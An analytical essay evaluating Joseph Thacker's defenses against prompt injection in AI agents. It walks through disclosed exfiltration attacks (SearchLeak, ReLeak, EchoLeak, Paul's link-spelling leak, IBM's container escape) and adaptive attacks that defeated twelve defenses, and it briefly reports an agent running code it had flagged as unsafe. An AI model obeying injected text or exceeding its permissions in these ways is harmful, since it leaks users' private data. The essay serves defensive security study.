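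PromptArmor reports that the attack worked in all five of its trials. Most such reports provide less evidence, but an attack with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed in all five trials about 5% of the time. The trials also assume that the victim has already installed the malicious skill, and PromptArmor doesn't estimate how often that happens. Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model, followed the same instructions and searched more thoroughly, so it leaked more documents than Cowork's automatic setting, which switched between Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

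PromptArmor called this a risk of Cowork's design rather than a specific bug. Willison (2026) said that preventing data theft was still the biggest challenge in designing agents. PromptArmor also found that code in Cowork's sandbox could communicate with an attacker's server (*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*). PromptArmor reported that flaw on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on August 19 that it had mitigated the flaw.

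The closest parallel to the Bard case is SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained instructions for Copilot. Copilot then searched the victim's email and put what it found into an image address. Copilot's website was supposed to make image code harmless, but only did so once the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image.

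Copilot's content security policy should still have blocked the request, but it allowed images from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which has a feature that fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing passed the stolen text to the attacker's server. As Google had with Bard, Microsoft trusted its own domain without accounting for how outsiders could use it.

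Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and labeled it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that its numerical severity score was only 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither score measures how many people attackers have targeted.

These disclosures don't show how common such attacks are. Researchers choose which products to examine and publish the attempts that succeed, so there is no count of the products on which attacks failed. Other companies' agents do have the problem, though. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click leak of work tickets and internal documents.

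The newest case, from December 3, 2026, is by the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three more zero-click ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each starts with an email the victim never has to open, as Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. The next time the victim asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot may retrieve the email and follow the instructions inside.

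The data could then leave through an image that Bing fetched, a link in a file that Copilot created, or code that got around the sandbox's network restrictions. Nobody had to read the file, because Microsoft's background processing opened the link. Each route has its own official vulnerability number, which fits Thacker's view that similar injections can expose separate bugs.

Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, and said it knew of no affected customers. Microsoft fixed the code tool on September 17, the generated files on November 11 and the Bing route on November 15. It had patched SearchLeak by June, but that fix had not closed every route through Bing.

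## His advice on permissions and safe defaults, and how well it holds up

Thacker expects some prompt injections to succeed, so most of his defensive advice limits what an agent can do afterwards. In the 2023 primer, he recommended shared authorization, read-only access, sandboxing and rate limits. His 2025 guide added limits on how many actions an agent can chain together on its own. He calls these limits and shared authorization "low hanging fruit", but thinks prompt injection has no complete fix.

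He doesn't explain what each rule would do for a single product. The email assistant, which reads a user's mail, opens web pages and displays images, is a good test of the rules because the attacker wants the user's own data.

### The primer's four rules

Under shared authorization, an AI feature has the same access rights as the user it serves. Thacker suggests that the two share a login session or token, so that the database blocks any request from the feature that it would block from the user. A customer then can't get somebody else's records by asking a support chatbot for them. Some developers leave out this restriction. *How we hacked YC Spring 2025 batch's AI agents* (Brandel, 2025) describes attacks on three start-ups' agents, including one that exposed other users' records.

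The rule keeps one customer's email assistant out of another customer's mailbox, but it doesn't protect the user's own mail, which a hijacked assistant still has permission to read. Thacker doesn't mention this limit in the primer, but all three leaks in his November 2025 post depend on it.

Read-only access would stop an assistant from sending or deleting mail, but it wouldn't prevent a leak through a displayed image, because the user's browser requests the image and the assistant's mailbox permissions don't affect that request. Thacker demonstrates the image leak but doesn't connect it to this rule. Opening a web page also counts as reading, so a read-only assistant could still leak data that way.

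Sandboxing matters only if the assistant runs code. Thacker wrote that doing this safely would take a "nearly perfect" sandbox, and that OpenAI's Code Interpreter had achieved one. A sandbox protects the developer's servers from hostile code, but it protects the user's mail only if the code can't access the mail or can't make outside connections.

Thacker recommends rate limits partly to control costs. He had heard of a company losing as much as $25,000 to people who used its model for their own purposes. He also noticed that his own attacks involved trying the same prompt over and over, which a developer could detect. Limits on the user's account do little to protect the email assistant, since the attacker doesn't use that account and needs only one email to work. Rate limits might slow down an attacker who practices on their own account.

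### Limits on what the agent does next

The guide's limits on actions apply after the model has read hostile content. Thacker suggests blocking further actions once the agent has used its browsing tool, requiring the user's confirmation before one response triggers another action, and capping the number of tools per turn.

The browsing rule works well when the hostile text is on a web page. The page may contain an instruction to search the mailbox, but the software blocks any further tool call. As written, though, the rule doesn't cover instructions that arrive by email, because reading a mailbox isn't browsing. A developer would have to extend it to every tool that returns text from strangers. The block would also have to last as long as that text stays in the context, or the instruction could take effect after the user's next message.

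Even the extended rule misses the image leak. The assistant makes one permitted call to read the mail, which returns both the login code and the attacker's instruction, then writes an answer with the code in an image address. The rule doesn't catch this because displaying an answer isn't a tool call. A cap on tools per turn wouldn't stop this leak either, and it would have to be very low to stop the other route, since searching the mailbox and opening an address takes only two calls.

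These limits also make the assistant less useful. A user might ask it to find a hotel's name in an email and look up the check-in time. That request needs the same two steps as the theft, so software that blocks the theft will also block the request unless it asks the user.

In November 2025 Thacker proposed a separate fix for each way out:

- For images, the application should ask before loading anything external, or allow only a few trusted domains.
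- For email, the user should approve every message before it goes out.
- For web requests, the safest choice is to forbid them. The next best is approval, and a third option is to open only addresses the user has supplied.

The list of trusted domains is weaker than it sounds. The leaks from Bard and Copilot both went through domains that the companies trusted, so the list prevents leaks only if none of the sites on it can pass data to outsiders.

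Anthropic used a looser version of the rule about addresses in its Claude chatbot. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, and could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul exploited that last permission in 2026. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The sequence of requests revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages. Thacker's stricter version would have blocked the attack.

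### User approval and isolation in practice

Several of Thacker's fixes rely on a person noticing a bad request. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this approach in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*. Their IBM team tested two proprietary agents in 2025, one of which proposed fixes for bugs reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. That agent started work when a repository's owner tagged a bug report, and its developers treated the tag as consent to everything the agent then did.

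Anyone able to open a bug report could attack the agent. The testers put instructions inside a link with no visible text, so the owner saw only blank space while the agent read the raw text. The agent also gave detailed feedback when an injection failed, so an attacker could practice on their own repository before choosing a victim.

Thacker goes further and wants the user to approve each outgoing message or request, but people are bad at that too. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent, Claude Code, each received one clearly dangerous command to approve, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic reported that its "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead, would have blocked 89%. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but Willison finds it believable that automatic review is better than constant prompts.

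Coding agents ask for permission so often that people learn to approve requests without reading them. An email assistant that asked only before sending mail would interrupt much less, and a message to an unknown address would look odd to someone who had requested a summary. So Thacker's rule probably works better for sending email than for web requests, which an agent may make dozens of times in one task. The application still has to show the whole message, including any invisible characters.

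The IBM team also found weak isolation. The GitHub agent could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands had little-known options that could start other commands. The testers used this to take control of the agent's container, the supposedly isolated environment it ran in, and could then reach stored copies of other repositories. In the second product, a platform for building agents, the model identified some code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. The platform didn't restrict outgoing connections, and files from one session were still there in later ones.

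These findings support Thacker's warning about sandboxes but count against his guide's recommendation of role-based access control, which gives each type of user a fixed set of rights. Eykholt and colleagues consider this insufficient for agents, because untrusted text influences what an agent does with those rights. They would check each tool call against its circumstances, such as the current task, who owns the repository and how sensitive the data is. For the email assistant, such a check could allow a search for one hotel booking and refuse a search for login codes. Their evidence comes from two unnamed products and includes no success rates, so it shows how these safeguards can fail but not how often.

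### How agents log in

An agent needs some way to prove to other services that it may act for its user. In May 2024 Thacker divided this problem by customer:

- **Consumer agents** would send messages and order rides. He agreed with Paul Klein, founder of the browser company Browserbase, that Apple and Google would dominate this group because phones already connect to people's apps.
- **Business agents** would at first work within one company's products, with login providers such as Okta perhaps linking several applications later.
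- **Other agents** would work across a person's applications without a company login system behind them. His main example was Open Interpreter.

For the third group, Thacker thought users might accept more risk, and he predicted that people would "simply grant the agent access to their machine and accounts" until something better came along. He was not recommending this, since three months earlier he had called it "quite unsafe" to give an agent access to his own services.

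The forecast has held up well. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, is very close to what Thacker described. It gained more than 100,000 stars (public bookmarks, which measure interest, not use) on GitHub in its first week in January 2026, according to freeCodeCamp. One early user had it handle emails with car dealers for several days and saved $4,200. Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw typically runs with all the privileges of the person who installed it, and that its main session has no sandbox by default. An injected instruction could in theory make the agent rewrite its own settings and turn off its protections.

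Businesses have been careless too, which he didn't predict. In August 2026 The Hacker News warned that companies were exposing secrets through the servers that connect agents to tools, by granting excessive permissions and storing passwords in plain text.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better solution, in which agents could use existing login standards. The July document is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and was written by people at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta. The draft expires in January 2027.

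The draft relies on OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. The user approves limited access, and the agent receives a token that identifies both the agent and the user. The agent should request only the permissions its task needs, and its credentials should expire quickly. The model must never have access to those credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. Kasselman and colleagues reject identifying agents by permanent API keys, the fixed passwords that many programs use.

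Much of this matches what Thacker proposed in February 2024. He wanted a verifiable identity for each agent, limited permissions through OAuth or something like it, a log of every action, and extra approval for spending money or changing settings. The draft is stricter about approval. It requires the service that issues the token to confirm the request, for example through a notification on the user's phone, and doesn't count clicking "OK" in the agent's own window as authorization.

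It also improves on the primer's version of shared authorization. If an agent uses the user's session, other services can't tell the agent from the user, and the agent has all the user's rights. A separate token can carry fewer rights, and the user can cancel it without logging out.

None of this stops the theft of a login code from the email assistant. The assistant needs permission to read mail, and a hijacked assistant would use a valid token. To prevent this, someone would have to turn "summarize today's mail" into a permission that excludes login codes, which the draft leaves out of its scope. Thacker's cruder suggestion from 2024, to give agents their own email addresses and phone numbers, may protect people better for now. He called access to a personal mailbox "unwise".

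### Are filters worth having?

Thacker's guide lists several ways to detect or resist injection. He considers blocking known phrases one of the least effective, because an attacker can reword them. He has more hope for models trained to recognize attacks, and expected some company to sell detection "with low latency and high accuracy". He also suggests choosing a resistant model, such as Gray Swan's Cygnet, and accepting that it will refuse more requests.

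Willison objects to relying on any of these. In his view, "99% is a failing grade" in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He also worries that talk of several layers of defense creates false confidence. Microsoft had two such layers in Copilot before EchoLeak, the email attack disclosed in 2025. Willison explains that the attackers got past its injection classifier by writing as though to the human recipient, without mentioning AI. They got past its link filter by writing links in a less common way.

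The best test of this dispute is *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study of 12 defenses by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. It compared fixed attacks with attacks that adapt to each defense. Some adaptive attacks used the model's internal calculations to improve the attack text, and these worked least well. Others trained an attacking model by trial and error, over 32 sessions of five rounds each, or had a model write candidate attacks and revise the most promising.

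These are the success rates Willison reproduces:

| Type of defense | Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwich | 21% | 95% |
| | RPO | 0% | 99% |
| Extra training of the model | Circuit Breaker | 8% | 100% |
| | StruQ | 62% | 100% |
| | SecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
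| | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| | Model Armor | 0% | 90% |
| Check using a secret | Data Sentinel | 0% | 80% |
| | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The researchers also ran a contest with 500 people and a $20,000 prize fund, and the contestants defeated every defense. The filters held up slightly better than added wording or extra training, but the best filter still failed 71% of the time. The table shows that Thacker was too optimistic about detection, at least with the methods available in 2025, but it doesn't rank the defenses, because some target jailbreaks and others injection.

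Results from 2026 support him more. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few written rules against obeying emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed, although Google suspended the assistant's account because of the volume of mail. This test is close to the case of the email assistant, and it suggests that a well-trained model now stops most casual attackers.

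Anthropic also commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code in auto mode. All 720 attempts failed against three recent models, but they covered only 72 scenarios, so the true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be about 4%. Later that month Rehberger reported the archive attack on Claude Code and said it worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup.

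Willison is therefore right that a filter shouldn't be the only thing stopping a stranger from causing irreversible harm. But he goes too far if "failing grade" means a filter is worthless. A filter can greatly reduce successful attacks, which matters to a company with millions of users. It may also be the only option for a product such as the AI security analyst, which has no excess permissions to remove. Thacker has moved closer to Willison. By November 2025 he was telling developers to focus on the application's architecture instead of rules they hope the model will follow.

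Thacker and Willison already agreed on one design. The primer recommends Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern for features that need powerful tools, although Thacker called the claim that AI can't mitigate injection "contested." In this pattern, one model has the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes along the second model's output without showing it to the first.

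In the email assistant, the first model would plan to fetch today's mail, have the second model summarize it, and display the result. A hostile email could still falsify the summary, but it couldn't start a mailbox search or open a web page. The application would have to display the summary as plain text, or the second model could leak the code through an image. The drawback is that the assistant can't choose its next step based on what an email says, so a user couldn't tell it to "do whatever Ana asks in her message".

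### Does testing matter most?

Thacker calls continual testing "the most important mitigation of all", because developers can't otherwise know whether their defenses work. In the same paragraph he offers to do this testing for a fee and recommends starting a bug bounty program. He earns money from both, so his claim needs independent evidence.

The 12 defenses looked much weaker once determined attackers tried them, and the IBM team found serious holes in commercial products that had gone through internal review. Testing has also become cheaper, as Thacker's hackbot shows. But most of the findings he describes are ordinary web flaws, so they are weak evidence of how well a bot would test for prompt injection.

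But a test only finds problems, and somebody still has to fix them and tell users. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws but published no advisories, so people running older versions may never learn that they are exposed. A clean test result also goes out of date as soon as someone invents a new attack, as happened with auto mode.

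Removing a capability protects users even from attacks nobody has thought of, so permissions belong at the top of Thacker's list, with testing to check them.

### The industry's list

Large AI developers now recommend much the same measures. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body those developers founded, recommends minimal permissions, sandboxes, confirmation before high-stakes actions, and classifiers to supplement fixed limits. It warns against relying on detection alone and raises the concern that people who click through approvals create only an illusion of oversight.

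The brief covers several dangers that Thacker's list doesn't. An attacker can plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, where it may affect tasks weeks later. A tool from another company may be malicious, so some developers keep directories of tools they have checked. The brief also describes CaMeL, which develops the dual-model idea. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so the software can refuse to send mailbox text to an address from a stranger's email.

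Thacker is more specific elsewhere. The brief has no equivalent of his rate limits or his cap on tools per turn, and it doesn't state shared authorization as a rule. It also repeatedly mentions that security makes agents less usable, which is fair but also convenient for companies that sell agents.

The largest difference is in how long permissions last. Under Thacker's rules, the developer mostly sets an agent's permissions once, when building it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting each permission only when a task needs it and removing it immediately afterwards. An email assistant could then lose access to the mailbox before it opened a web page, though any mail it had already read would still be in its context. The Forum lists this as an open research question, partly because many people want agents for recurring jobs that need the same access each time, such as updating a calendar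 from the inbox every day.
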